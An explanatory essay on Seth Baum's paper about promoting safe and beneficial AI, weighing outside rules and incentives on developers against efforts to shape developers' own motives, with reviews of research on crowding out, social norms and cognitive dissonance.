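# Seth Baum on extrinsic and intrinsic measures for promoting safe AI

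## What Baum's paper asks and what it claims

The effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society depend a good deal on how people design it. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) asks what would lead AI developers to choose designs that are safe and good for society, which he calls "beneficial AI". Governments and institutions can press developers from outside with rules, rewards and penalties. Other measures try to influence what developers themselves want. Baum claims that these measures are at least as important as outside pressure, and that what developers want can determine whether outside pressure works.

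Seth Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011 and has directed it since. The think tank studies threats to civilisation such as nuclear war, climate change and AI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, quotes Baum describing GCRI's main AI project as "risk analysis for computers taking over the world and killing everyone." *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, followed by a geography doctorate on climate change, and an affiliation with Columbia University's Center for Research on Environmental Decisions that lasted until 2016. Many of the paper's examples come from this environmental background.

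The paper came out online in September 2016 and in print in November 2017, in the journal *AI & Society*, where Baum has been an associate editor since 2016. It was also the first in a new series of working papers at his institute, GCRI, which announced this in *Working Paper*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, provided part of the funding, probably through the $100,000 grant of 2015 that Baum and his colleague Anthony Barrett held for modelling how people might come to build superintelligence. In the acknowledgments, Baum thanks several people for conversations, including Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher newly at OpenAI and later chief executive of Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, who later funded GCRI.

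### The technical and the social challenge

Baum divides the work of improving AI design into two challenges. The technical challenge is to develop designs that are safe and beneficial. The social challenge, which he addresses, is to get developers to use them.

Two of Amodei's examples show the difference between designing safe AI and getting developers to use safe designs. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded Baum interviewing Amodei about a paper on accidents in machine learning, a month before Baum's own paper appeared. In the first example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path, because its objective doesn't mention the vase. Finding an objective that spares the vase is a technical problem. In the second, a cleaning robot asks its owner about every object before throwing anything away. It would make no mistakes about what to keep, but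 Amodei remarked that no one would sell it. In that case a safe design exists and goes unused, which is the situation Baum worries about. The example also shows that the two challenges are connected, since the robot's makers would need much less persuading if engineers could make the safe design less tiresome.

Baum's paper covers both AI that exists or will exist soon and superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent and capable than humans. Considering the two together was contentious in 2016. At that year's White House symposia on AI, Conn heard researchers insist that talks should deal only with short-term issues, then heard the same researchers describe work on control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October, Baum (2016) argued for considering the two together. In both of his examples, a machine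 built for one goal could cause other harm. A drone programmed to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to work on the stock market should not physically attack people.

The pairing also has a social reason. A researcher who ignores the consequences of today's systems will presumably ignore those of later ones. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, adds that attitudes may outlast the technology that prompted them. What is now long-term AI may one day be near-term AI, he argues, and researchers who had learned to care about social effects would carry that concern over. He cites the durability of norms against slavery, racism and sexism as a reason to think such attitudes can last. The comparison is hopeful, but it does not show that a professional norm among engineers would hold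 as well under commercial pressure.

### The AI field as Baum saw it in 2016

Baum starts from the premise that the AI field concentrated on making systems more capable, with little regard for their social impacts. He was describing the field as it was in 2016.

He traced the attitude to what scientists and engineers count as good work. The United States National Science Foundation judges funding proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", and Baum notes that researchers often consider the broader impacts less important. Computer scientists who share that outlook see their role as advancing the technology and leave its social side to others. Baum told Amodei that when he raised social questions as a young engineer, his colleagues' answer was in effect "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work." He also borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that civil engineers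 do not talk about building bridges that don't fall down because, for them, that is what building a bridge means.

Amodei's account was milder. He had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on these problems, and he did not much mind if even a large part of the field left them to others, since research depends on specialisation. He cared about whether enough people worked on them. He thought the share had been too low a year earlier and was now rising.

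Baum said in the same conversation that many AI researchers "do actually care about the social impacts of their work", which is in slight tension with "little regard" in his abstract. The two are compatible if that concern seldom affected their work. Baum suggested as much when he wondered whether people who ignore the subject were a bigger obstacle than people who push back against it. This matters for his thesis because indifferent people are probably easier to win over than hostile ones. Both men were well-placed observers, but they were giving impressions rather than survey results, and one of them was looking back on engineering generally.

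### Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

Baum calls a measure extrinsic if it imposes constraints or incentives on developers to make them pursue beneficial AI even if they do not want to, and intrinsic if it encourages them to want to pursue it. He cites a 2012 article by Markowitz and Shariff on climate change and moral judgement for the distinction, so the vocabulary comes partly from environmental psychology.

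A constraint requires or forbids certain designs. The AI example in the plan for Baum's grant, which Kumar reproduces, is that governments may be able to require superintelligence researchers to build in safety measures. An incentive rewards or penalises certain designs but leaves the choice open. Liability for accidents would be an incentive. If the maker of a self-driving car must pay when the car injures someone, it has a financial reason to prefer a safer design, even though no law forbids the less safe one. Baum remarked to Amodei that liability is hard to apply to AI because programmers do not intend the harm, yet they build systems that are almost bound to behave unpredictably.

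In a note to the paper, Baum points out that penalties on finished technologies are less relevant to AI that could be catastrophic, a limit that matters for superintelligence. There might be no penalty large enough to make up for the damage, and in the extreme case no one would be alive to impose it. An incentive against that kind of AI would have to take effect while developers were still building it.

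Baum reasons that extrinsic measures generally rest on the premise that designers do not want to choose beneficial designs, since otherwise no one would need the measures. For this reason, the measures usually include ways to check compliance and punish violations. Baum adds in a note that rewards need less enforcement because AI groups will tend to seek rewards and avoid penalties. The premise does not fit every case, though. A company may want the safer design but fear that a rival will skip it and reach the market first. A rule that binds both companies would then help a developer that already wanted the safer design.

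Baum sorts his material under three headings: extrinsic measures, what he calls the intrinsic aspects of extrinsic measures, and dedicated intrinsic measures. The second heading covers developers' reactions to an outside rule or reward. The third covers measures whose whole purpose is to make developers want to pursue beneficial AI.

The safety requirement for superintelligence, along with any inspections and fines that enforce it, is an extrinsic measure. Its intrinsic aspect is researchers' attitude toward it, whether they welcome it as good sense or resent it as meddling. If a respected researcher tried to persuade colleagues that safety is part of their job, independently of any rule, that would be a dedicated intrinsic measure. So would an attempt to change the field's social norms, which are a group's shared expectations about what its members do or ought to do.

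Extrinsic and intrinsic measures overlap somewhat. If colleagues shun a researcher over a reckless design, that is a social sanction, which Baum classes as extrinsic because it is an incentive that works through a penalty. But he grants that social sanctions can also cultivate norms, and his summary of the paper lists stigma against harmful AI among the dedicated intrinsic measures. The same act can evidently count as either kind, depending on whether one looks at the penalty it imposes or the expectation it creates. This matters little for the classification unless someone tries to add up the effects of each kind separately.

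### Three claims of different strength

Baum's thesis contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

Baum begins by saying that earlier research on promoting beneficial AI focused on extrinsic measures. He cites a 2014 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy of proposed responses to the risk from advanced AI, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which he describes as discussing predominantly extrinsic measures. He allows one notable exception, Russell's wish to change "how practitioners define what they do." Baum may understate this exception. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* calls for research on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on capability. Whatever policies it also discusses, an appeal from researchers to researchers about what deserves their effort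 looks much like an intrinsic measure. Baum's claim is therefore more defensible as a description of what earlier authors analysed than of what they were doing.

Baum's central claim is that intrinsic measures are "at least as important" as extrinsic ones. The two could therefore be equally important, and the claim does not imply that regulation is unnecessary. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Baum as wary of regulation, which is fair only if it means he is wary of rules that ignore how developers will react. In his *Bulletin* column, Baum says that governments should create AI policy and that new applications call for dedicated regulations. But he complains that governments have little capacity to regulate well, because computer science has less of a tradition of engaging with policy than biotechnology or nuclear engineering, much of the tech world is libertarian, and private-sector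 salaries keep experts out of public service.

Baum later proposed a remedy that combines extrinsic and intrinsic measures. He suggested that if the norm of working for society's benefit were strong enough, some AI experts would accept lower salaries to take government posts because it was the right thing to do. Their own motives would then help to staff the bodies that write and enforce the rules.

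The remaining claim is that intrinsic factors "can determine the success of extrinsic measures." A rule that developers accept may need hardly any enforcement, while one they resent may fail or even backfire. The word "can" makes this the easiest of the three claims to defend, since a few clear cases would establish it and a heavily enforced rule that worked despite resentment would not refute it.

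The point that developers' reactions "can determine" whether rules succeed lends less support than it may seem to the central claim that intrinsic factors are "at least as important" as extrinsic ones. If reactions were decisive only now and then, a regulator could treat them as a detail of drafting. The central claim needs them to be decisive often, and Baum's abstract and summary don't estimate how often they are. The claim is also about factors, meaning what developers think and feel, so it mainly supports designing rules with those reactions in mind. It provides little evidence about whether a campaign to change norms would succeed, so dedicated intrinsic measures need evidence of their own.

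Baum concludes that anyone who wants to promote beneficial AI must study the social psychology of AI research communities, meaning how their members influence one another and respond to outsiders. He argues that before choosing a measure, a policymaker needs to know whom developers respect, what they regard as their job and how they feel about government.

### An argument by analogy

Baum explains that he drew on more closely studied fields, such as environmental protection, because there was very little research on promoting beneficial AI in 2016. He cites work on water conservation, tax compliance, climate communication and efforts to recast nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem, along with laboratory studies of how payment affects motivation. He argues, broadly, that because AI developers are people too, they will probably respond to rules, rewards and appeals much as people did in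 these settings.

How far these findings apply to AI developers depends on how similar the settings are. Someone deciding how long to run the shower acts more or less alone and gives up little by changing. An AI developer usually works for an organisation, answers to a manager, and may have a career or a fortune at stake in the design. General findings about resentment and group expectations may well apply in both settings, but the size of an effect might differ, and even a thoroughly persuaded developer may lack the authority to change the product. The environmental record is also mixed. Baum notes that American environmentalists long favoured taxes on pollution, hoping that industry would accept them more easily than constraints, but industry largely avoided the taxes too.

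Still, analogy was a stopgap here. Researchers can interview and survey AI developers and watch how they respond to new rules, so they can directly test much of what Baum had to borrow from other fields. Such direct evidence is not available for some of his other work. He told Kumar that "we can't just look at the data" on the danger from superintelligence, because no such catastrophe has ever happened and the technology does not exist.

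## How developers' reactions decide whether outside rules work

If a government requires companies to build a certain safety feature into their AI systems, lawmakers have to define the feature, inspectors have to find out which companies have built it, and a regulator or court has to punish those that haven't. Developers' opinion of the rule affects its enforcement, because inspectors depend on developers for much of what they learn. An engineer who thinks the rule is sensible may point out a fault that no outsider would notice, while one who thinks it is foolish can satisfy its wording and keep quiet about any remaining problems.

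This dependence is especially strong in AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out that the safety of many AI products is hard to gauge until they reach the market. Later penalties are little use for a potentially catastrophic system, so a regulator would have to detect a breach during development, when hardly anyone except the developers can see it.

Baum illustrates the range of possible reactions with two examples from outside technology. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although officials rarely enforce them. A constitutional amendment against flag burning might lead people to burn more flags, to protest government repression of free speech. The flag example is weaker evidence because Baum only reports what people sometimes believe would happen, but it does show how a rule can backfire rather than just fail. If developers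 merely evade a safety requirement, society is roughly where it was without one. But if researchers came to see releasing a forbidden model as a defence of scientific freedom, the ban could cause releases that would not otherwise have happened.

Incentives can also provoke a backlash, as when American industry resisted pollution taxes. The attitudes of the people a measure targets can therefore matter even before the measure is adopted.

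### Laws that work by announcing a norm

Baum cites two legal scholars whose work helps to explain why the dog laws succeeded. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) distinguishes law's role in "making statements" from its role in controlling behaviour directly. He focuses mainly on statements meant to change social norms, and he adds that legislators should not enact a statement with bad consequences, however noble it seems. By that test, a flag-burning ban that led to more flag burning would be a mistake even for people who hate to see flags burn.

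In *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, Cooter (2000) describes how such a statement can change behaviour. After Berkeley, California, passed an ordinance on dog mess, its sidewalks became much cleaner, although officials never issued a citation. Residents had become more willing to complain to inconsiderate owners, and owners who expected complaints cleaned up. No-smoking signs in American airports worked in much the same way.

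Cooter's explanation is that people differ in how much trouble they will take to obey a norm, and that obeying often becomes easier compared with disobeying as more people obey, because the remaining offenders come under more pressure. In his example graph, obedience falls to zero if fewer than 20% of people obey and settles at 50% if more than 20% do. Because people act on what they expect others to do, expecting either outcome can bring it about. A credible enough government can therefore move a group from the lower outcome to the higher one just by announcing a rule.

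Adding a legal penalty lowers the threshold in Cooter's graph to about 15% and raises the upper level to about 65%. Getting people to care more about the norm has exactly the same effect, but Cooter says he chose the numbers to make the two match, so this isn't evidence for Baum's claim that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones.

Announcements can also fail to change behavior. People in France often ignored smoking bans, and Americans flouted the prohibition of alcohol. Cooter thinks French and American smokers probably responded differently because they had already internalized the norm to different degrees, and he advises officials to wait until conditions are right before announcing a ban. This fits Baum's view that attitudes can decide whether a rule works. A regulator's announcement may tip a group that is nearly ready to accept a rule, but it will do little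 otherwise.

Unlike smoking in an airport, which anyone nearby can smell, skipping an AI safety test may be visible only to the team that does it. For an AI safety rule to enforce itself as the dog ordinance did, the complaints would have to come mostly from colleagues.

### When payments and penalties weaken motivation

A rule or reward can also weaken people's existing motivation, an effect known as crowding out. Baum cites Deci's *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), which reported the experiments that started this line of research. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes those experiments in detail.

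In the first experiment, 24 people worked on spatial puzzles in three sessions on different days. In the second session, one group could earn $1 for each puzzle solved, while the other group didn't know about the money. Before the third session, the experimenter told the paid group that the budget had run out. The first and third sessions each included an eight-minute break when the experimenter left the room and participants could keep working on the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked. An observer secretly recorded how long they spent on the puzzles. The paid group spent much less time on them in the last break than in the first, and their interest fell more than the unpaid group's.

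Deci also tried this at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers received 50 cents a headline for three weeks and another team received nothing extra. After the payments stopped, the team that had been paid per headline hardly improved, while the other team kept getting faster. In a third experiment he used praise instead of money, and the praised participants kept their interest in the puzzles. Deci reasoned that people who are paid feel they are acting for the money and no longer by choice, whereas people who are praised learn that they are good at something.

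These studies were small. Ryan and colleagues call the first one statistically underpowered, and its result was only marginally significant. Richard Ryan developed a theory of motivation with Deci, so this criticism comes from someone sympathetic to the research. Calder had already raised several methodological problems in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (1975).

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) later combined 128 studies. Rewards for working on a task lowered people's later free-choice motivation by 0.40 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another), rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for performing well by 0.28. The first two effects were less than half as large when researchers instead asked people how interesting they found the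 task.

Cameron and colleagues (2001) disagreed in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, concluding that rewards in general do not harm motivation and that rewards for low-interest tasks increase it. If they are right about dull tasks, regulators have less reason to worry about paying for safety work such as documentation and routine testing, which many engineers presumably find dull.

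More recently, Lehtivuori's *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023) analysed 142 laboratory experiments and again found that rewards weakened free-choice motivation, by 0.28 overall and by 0.48 when people had to complete a task to earn them. Unexpected rewards had no significant effect, and positive feedback raised motivation by 0.33. In 42 workplace samples, Lehtivuori found no significant overall link between rewards and motivation, but performance pay was associated with slightly lower motivation when employees saw it as more controlling than informative (a correlation of −0.10). The workplace studies are observational, so they can't establish cause and effect. Still, the pattern is what Baum would expect if a payment's effect depends on how people perceive it.

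The puzzle experiments also differ from regulation in timing. Deci measured motivation after the payments stopped, and he did not deny that rewards work while they last. A safety rule normally stays in force. His results are therefore most relevant to what developers do when a rule lapses, or in matters it does not cover.

### From enjoyment to a sense of duty

A larger difficulty is that Deci and his successors mostly studied whether people enjoy a task, while Baum is concerned with whether developers want a good outcome for society. A developer who finds safety testing tedious may still do it carefully out of concern for the people who will use the system. People's loss of interest in puzzles is weak evidence about whether developers would keep that kind of concern if they faced a fine.

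Some research deals with motives closer to those Baum has in mind. Atiq (2014), in *Why Motives Matter*, reviews several examples from law and economics. When a day-care centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and the increase persisted after the centre dropped the fine. In Switzerland, researchers asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their area. About half agreed when the researchers didn't mention compensation, but only a quarter did when offered $2,175 to $6,525. Only 6% of respondents took the size of the payment as a sign of the risk, so the researchers concluded that the money had displaced public spirit.

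The day-care case fills part of the gap in the puzzle experiments, because behaviour got worse while the fine was in force. A common interpretation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and now felt they were paying for the extra hour. A large AI company might likewise come to treat a modest fine as a business expense. Atiq notes that scholars think sanctions are less likely to crowd out other motives when they look like punishments than when they look like prices. If so, the wording of a penalty and the blame attached to it could matter as well as its size.

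Atiq also cites surveys of more than two thousand employees, in which the legal scholar Yuval Feldman found that financial rewards for whistleblowers often reduce reporting of illegal activity because they undermine the ethical motive to report. A regulator who relies on AI company staff to reveal what inspectors can't see would need to consider this before offering a bounty.

Atiq also grants that laws can reinforce people's motives as well as erode them, and that a sense of legal duty is often more than fear of punishment. The examples show that crowding out can affect civic motives, but not how often it does.

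### Weighing motivation against penalties

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Baum. Assume that a developer complies with a safety rule if

*own motivation + expected penalty ≥ cost of complying*,

where motivation means the cost the developer would willingly bear for the sake of a safe design. Complying costs 10. A developer who breaks the rule has a 30% chance of paying a fine of 10, so the expected penalty is 3.

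If a developer's motivation is 6, the fine adds 3 and brings the total to 9, which is too little, so the developer breaks the rule. If developers welcome the rule and it adds 2 to their motivation, the same fine brings the total to 11 and the developer complies.

A developer whose motivation is 11 would have built the safe design with no rule. If the rule causes resentment that lowers motivation by 5, motivation falls to 6 and the total to 9. The developer then stops complying, so the rule has made things worse. This happens only if the loss of motivation exceeds the expected penalty plus whatever motivation the developer had to spare, which together come to 4 here.

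The regulator can still secure compliance, and in this example enforcement doesn't have to be much stronger. With motivation down to 6, the expected penalty has to reach 4, which takes a fine of about 13.3 at the same 30% risk, or a 40% risk at the same fine. Strong enforcement can therefore outweigh resentment. Research on whistleblower rewards that Atiq cites suggests something similar, since intermediate payoffs caused crowding out more often than small or large ones.

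Raising the fine won't always work, however. If resentful developers also hide their work and the risk of detection drops to 20%, the fine has to rise to 20. If the company can't pay more than 12, no fine will be enough at either level of risk. The regulator would then have to detect more breaches, which depends partly on developers' cooperation, or rely on developers' own motivation.

This arithmetic supports Baum's claim that reactions *can* determine whether a rule succeeds. How often they do depends on how many developers are close enough to the threshold for a change of 2 or 5 to matter, which can be determined only with evidence about actual developers.

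### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) set out to gather some of that evidence in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*. They want to know what leads developers to explain and justify their decisions before anyone asks, for example by documenting them. In their model, rewards make developers feel more competent and more in control of their work, which increases their intrinsic motivation, while sanctions do the opposite. They expect more motivated developers to explain and justify their decisions unprompted more often.

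The 2024 paper does not test the model. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of sanctions for AI accountability and planned an experiment in which AI developers would respond to scenarios with and without rewards and sanctions. Such an experiment could show what developers say they would do, which may differ from what they do at work, where they have a manager and a release date.

Nguyen and colleagues favour bug bounties, which pay people for finding and reporting faults, and they mention a 2021 challenge at Twitter (now X) that applied the idea to algorithmic bias. They assume in their model that developers won't feel pressured by the reward. But a payment for each fault found looks a lot like Deci's dollar for each puzzle solved, and payments for completing a task are among those that most clearly reduced motivation in the laboratory. A bounty is therefore not an obvious way to make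 developers care more, though it may still be worth having for the faults it uncovers.

Like most laboratory research, Nguyen and colleagues define intrinsic motivation as enjoyment, so even a clear result would only partly answer Baum's question. To support the link between motivation and conduct, they cite Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford's 2014 meta-analysis of forty years of research, which associates intrinsic motivation with better performance. Its title states that intrinsic motivation and incentives "jointly predict performance", which is a reason to doubt that incentives usually cancel out the motivation they are added to, though performing a task well is not the same as choosing a safe design.

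Rewards may have an advantage over punishments even where resentment isn't a factor. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a technology race in which competitors may cut corners on safety to win. In the model, punishment slowed the unsafe competitors under some conditions, but amounted to over-regulation and reduced innovation under others. Rewards for following safety measures avoided that problem in several scenarios, and could speed up development while keeping it safe. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might not count the extra speed as a benefit.

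A more direct test of Baum's claim would measure developers' attitudes to a particular rule before it took effect, then compare compliance among companies that faced similar penalties and similar odds of inspection. If companies whose staff resented the rule complied much less than the others, that would support Baum's analogy with dog owners and flag burners with evidence from AI developers themselves. Enforcement would explain most of the compliance if both groups complied about equally.

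## Ways to make developers want beneficial AI

Extrinsic measures such as rules act on developers from outside, even when developers welcome them. Dedicated intrinsic measures work on developers' motives directly, so that they would choose beneficial AI even if no rule existed. In his summary, Baum lists social norms, respected messengers, framing and stigma. *AGI Safety Literature Review* also attributes to him the ideas of working through allies whose money developers want and getting developers to make public commitments. According to the review, he recommends using intrinsic measures either alone or together with extrinsic ones.

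### Norms, groups and meetings

In the review's account of Baum's plan, AI researchers would form and expand groups that openly promote safe AI, and hold conferences and meetings to promote it. A developer who attends learns that colleagues spend time on safety and think well of others who do.

Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, which are what people believe others do, and injunctive norms, which are what people believe others approve of. The two can conflict. If Baum was right that the field paid little attention to social impacts, developers who read an accurate report of what most of their peers did in 2016 would have learned that it was normal to neglect those impacts.

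Baum cites a field experiment that shows how such a message can backfire. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left two messages on each door, a week apart. Each message gave the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. For a randomly chosen half of the households, the researchers also drew a happy face if use was below average or a sad face if it was above.

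| Household's use at the start | Message | Before (kWh a day) | After (kWh a day) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Low users who learned only the average began to use more. Among low users who also received a happy face, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern was much the same three weeks after the second message, although the saving among high users who saw only the average was no longer statistically significant.

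Every household received a message, so the experiment had no untreated group. Households that use an unusual amount of electricity in one fortnight tend to use less in the next, and unusually frugal ones tend to use more, regardless of any message. This tendency, known as regression to the mean, could account for part of the changes in the table. The evidence for the effect of the face is stronger, because Schultz and colleagues assigned it at random. Even so, a rough calculation from their figures puts the difference between the two low-use groups at 0.65 kWh with a standard error of about 0.45, which could easily be chance. At the later reading the difference was 0.88 kWh with a standard error of about 0.43, just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

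Much larger trials did include untreated groups. The company Opower turned the idea into letters that compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. In *Social norms and energy conservation*, Allcott (2011) analysed randomised trials covering 600,000 American households and found that the letters cut electricity use by an average of 2.0%, about as much as a short-run price increase of 11 to 20% would. In an earlier working paper of the same name, Allcott (2009) found that the effect faded between letters when households received them only quarterly.

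Norm messages therefore work, but the effect is small. A 2% saving in electricity is worthwhile because every household's saving adds to the total. But if most of the danger from AI comes from one or two reckless projects, making the average developer slightly more careful will achieve little. Saving electricity also saves the household money, and nearly everyone approves of it. Schultz and colleagues list both features among the possible limits on how far their findings apply. A safer AI design, however, may cost its developer money.

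A norm's influence also depends on whose norm people think it is. In a 2018 retrospective on their experiment, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues describe Costa and Kahn's reanalysis of Opower data. Politically conservative households used more electricity after getting the letters if they had above-average use, didn't donate to environmental groups and had no renewable energy plan. Schultz and colleagues suspect that these households saw conservation as the norm of a group they wanted to distance themselves from. A safety group within AI could provoke the same reaction if other developers see it as a rival group.

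Baum later proposed replacing the field's near-term and long-term AI factions with a split between people who develop AI for intellectual reasons and people who do so for society's benefit. This would bring together everyone who cares about social effects, but it might also give developers with intellectual motives an identity to defend. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises the related questions of how the field can develop strong norms without making them rigid or biased, and how more people can come to feel like insiders in the debate.

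Organisers can address the awkward descriptive norm by pointing out that safety work is becoming more common. Schultz and colleagues mention early evidence that people respond to a behaviour that is still uncommon but spreading quickly. Amodei accurately told Baum that the share of researchers working on safety was rising, which is a message of this kind.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams that share information about their progress make a dangerous race more likely. A safety conference could therefore do some harm if rivals also learn there how far ahead the others are. The size of the group may also matter. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) treats ethical norms in AI as a social dilemma, in which each developer benefits if the others comply but would prefer to avoid the burden itself. It draws on work that favours starting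 in small groups where cooperation requires little of members and they think failure is likely without it. A few leading laboratories might fit that description better than a whole profession does.

### Messengers and allies

Baum favors using respected messengers because developers are more likely to listen to them. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, can tell engineers that safety is part of their job without sounding like an outsider who doesn't understand it. A successful messenger changes what developers think a competent colleague believes. But developers who respect someone's technical work may not respect their views on society, and they may come to see a messenger who campaigns for long enough mainly as a campaigner. The conservative households' reaction to Opower is indirect evidence that the source of a message matters, but it is little help in predicting which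 messengers AI developers would trust.

Allies have money as well as standing. According to the review, Baum's examples are car manufacturers and the military, which want AI that is safe to use. Researchers have a reason to meet these organisations' requirements because they want funding and research opportunities from them. A carmaker that will be blamed for crashes can insist on reliable software, and engineers who spend years meeting that demand may come to see reliability as part of good work.

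However, the ally's idea of safety may be narrower than society's. An army wants a weapon that obeys its operators and hits its target, but they can still use such a weapon badly. Developers with plenty of other customers can also turn the money down. And payment can crowd out the motive it is supposed to build, so that developers do the safety work only as long as the client asks for it.

### Why a race may have no winner

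Framing means choosing which features of a situation to emphasise. According to the review, Baum mainly objects to describing AI development as a winner-take-all race. Developers who see their work this way will regard time spent on safety as time given to a rival, and if the rival speeds up, they have a reason to cut more corners.

Being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is worthwhile only if the AGI is safe. Baum argues that developers who neglect safety for the sake of speed will likely build a very unsafe AGI, which would harm them along with everyone else. He wants people to emphasise that nobody would win in that case, and to talk less about a race. Unusually for an intrinsic measure, this argument could persuade a developer who doesn't care about society but wants to survive.

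The reframing is less persuasive to a developer who expects others to rush anyway. Suppose a rival's hurried system would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer's own hurried system a 30% chance. If the rival won't slow down, the developer can reduce the danger by finishing first, and so has a reason to race even while agreeing with everything Baum says. Both would be better off if they slowed down together and cut the risk to 5%, but neither can do that alone. The reframing is therefore a better argument for an agreement between developers than for restraint by one of them, and an agreement usually needs some outside way to check that everyone complies.

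*Against racing to AGI* also doubts that the winner of an AGI race could completely dominate the losers. If the winner could not, even a developer confident of building a safe system has less reason to hurry. The danger may also vary from race to race, so developers may dismiss a slogan that treats every race as equally hopeless. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a new economic model of firms competing to build AGI, which suggests that the best way to manage the risk may depend as much on economics as on technology.

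Powerful people also promote the opposite framing. A year after Baum's paper appeared, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* quotes the remark as typical of growing talk of an AI "arms race".

According to the review, Baum would also describe developers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and stress that a focus on safety does not threaten their jobs. An engineer can agree that a decent person would fix a particular flaw and still keep their self-respect, but if they are told that their life's work is wicked, they have every reason to look for holes in the argument.

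The promise about jobs has to be true, though. Safety work employs engineers, but abandoning a dangerous design could put others out of work, and they would remember who had reassured them. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly recommends talking less about inevitable harm and more about how people can design AI to serve the public good. Its advice is meant to shape public understanding, so it is not evidence of how developers would respond.

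### Public commitments and reminders

People often fail to do what they say they support. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau et al., 1992) cites a study of 500 people in which 94% favoured removing litter but only 2% picked up a piece the experimenter had planted.

Baum's answer relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct. As the review describes it, someone gets researchers to declare publicly that they care about safe AI, then reminds them when they fail to act on it. That person might be a colleague, an employer or a campaigner. Researchers may relieve the discomfort by coming to believe they want safe AI.

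Dickerson and colleagues tried a version of this at a university swimming pool in California during a drought. A student posing as a member of the campus water conservation office stopped 80 female swimmers on their way to the showers, all of whom said they favoured saving water. One group of 20 answered questions that reminded them they sometimes wasted water. Another group printed their names on a flyer urging others to take shorter showers. A "hypocrisy" group did both, and a control group did neither. A second student, who did not know which group each swimmer was in, secretly timed the showers while taking one herself.

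The hypocrisy group ran the water for an average of 220.5 seconds, 27% less than the control group's 301.8. But the swimmers who had only answered the questions or only signed the flyer averaged between 240 and 250 seconds, and the hypocrisy group's time was not significantly shorter than either of theirs. The interaction was not significant either, so the experiment did not show that the combination had an effect beyond that of its parts. In each of the three treated groups, 14 of the 20 swimmers turned off the water while soaping, compared with 7 in the control group. A reminder or a signature alone may account for much of the effect.

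A related study that Dickerson and colleagues cite provides better evidence for the effect of hypocrisy. After people had both spoken publicly in favour of condoms and recalled their own failures to use them, 83% bought condoms at a discount, significantly more than in any of the other three groups. Dickerson and colleagues also cite research in which a public commitment reduced household energy use for six months or more.

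A 2024 study weakened the case for dissonance theory. David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a classic experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people, asking some to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that writers who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than writers who feel they have no choice, but the psychologists found no significant difference. Both groups' attitudes did differ from those of people who wrote a neutral essay, so arguing for a position may change attitudes for some reason other than dissonance.

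The result counts most against using Baum's commitment measure to create a new desire for safe AI. It has less bearing on the swimmers, who already favoured saving water and only had to act on that view. Reminders could still help developers who care about social impacts to act on their own views, but would be of little use with developers who don't.

Someone also has to notice the lapse. Kantola, Syme and Campbell (1984), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Energy Conservation*, could rely on meter readings when they told households in Perth, Australia, that their high electricity use contradicted their stated attitudes. Aitken, McMahon and colleagues (1994), in *Reducing Residential Water Consumption with Feedback in Melbourne, Australia*, likewise gave residents their actual water use, on cards that also reminded them that they had agreed with statements about conservation. No meter records whether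 an AI developer has been careless, so the developer can dispute the reminder. The Melbourne cards also showed an artificially low average for comparison. This would be risky with developers, who might check the figure and stop trusting the sender.

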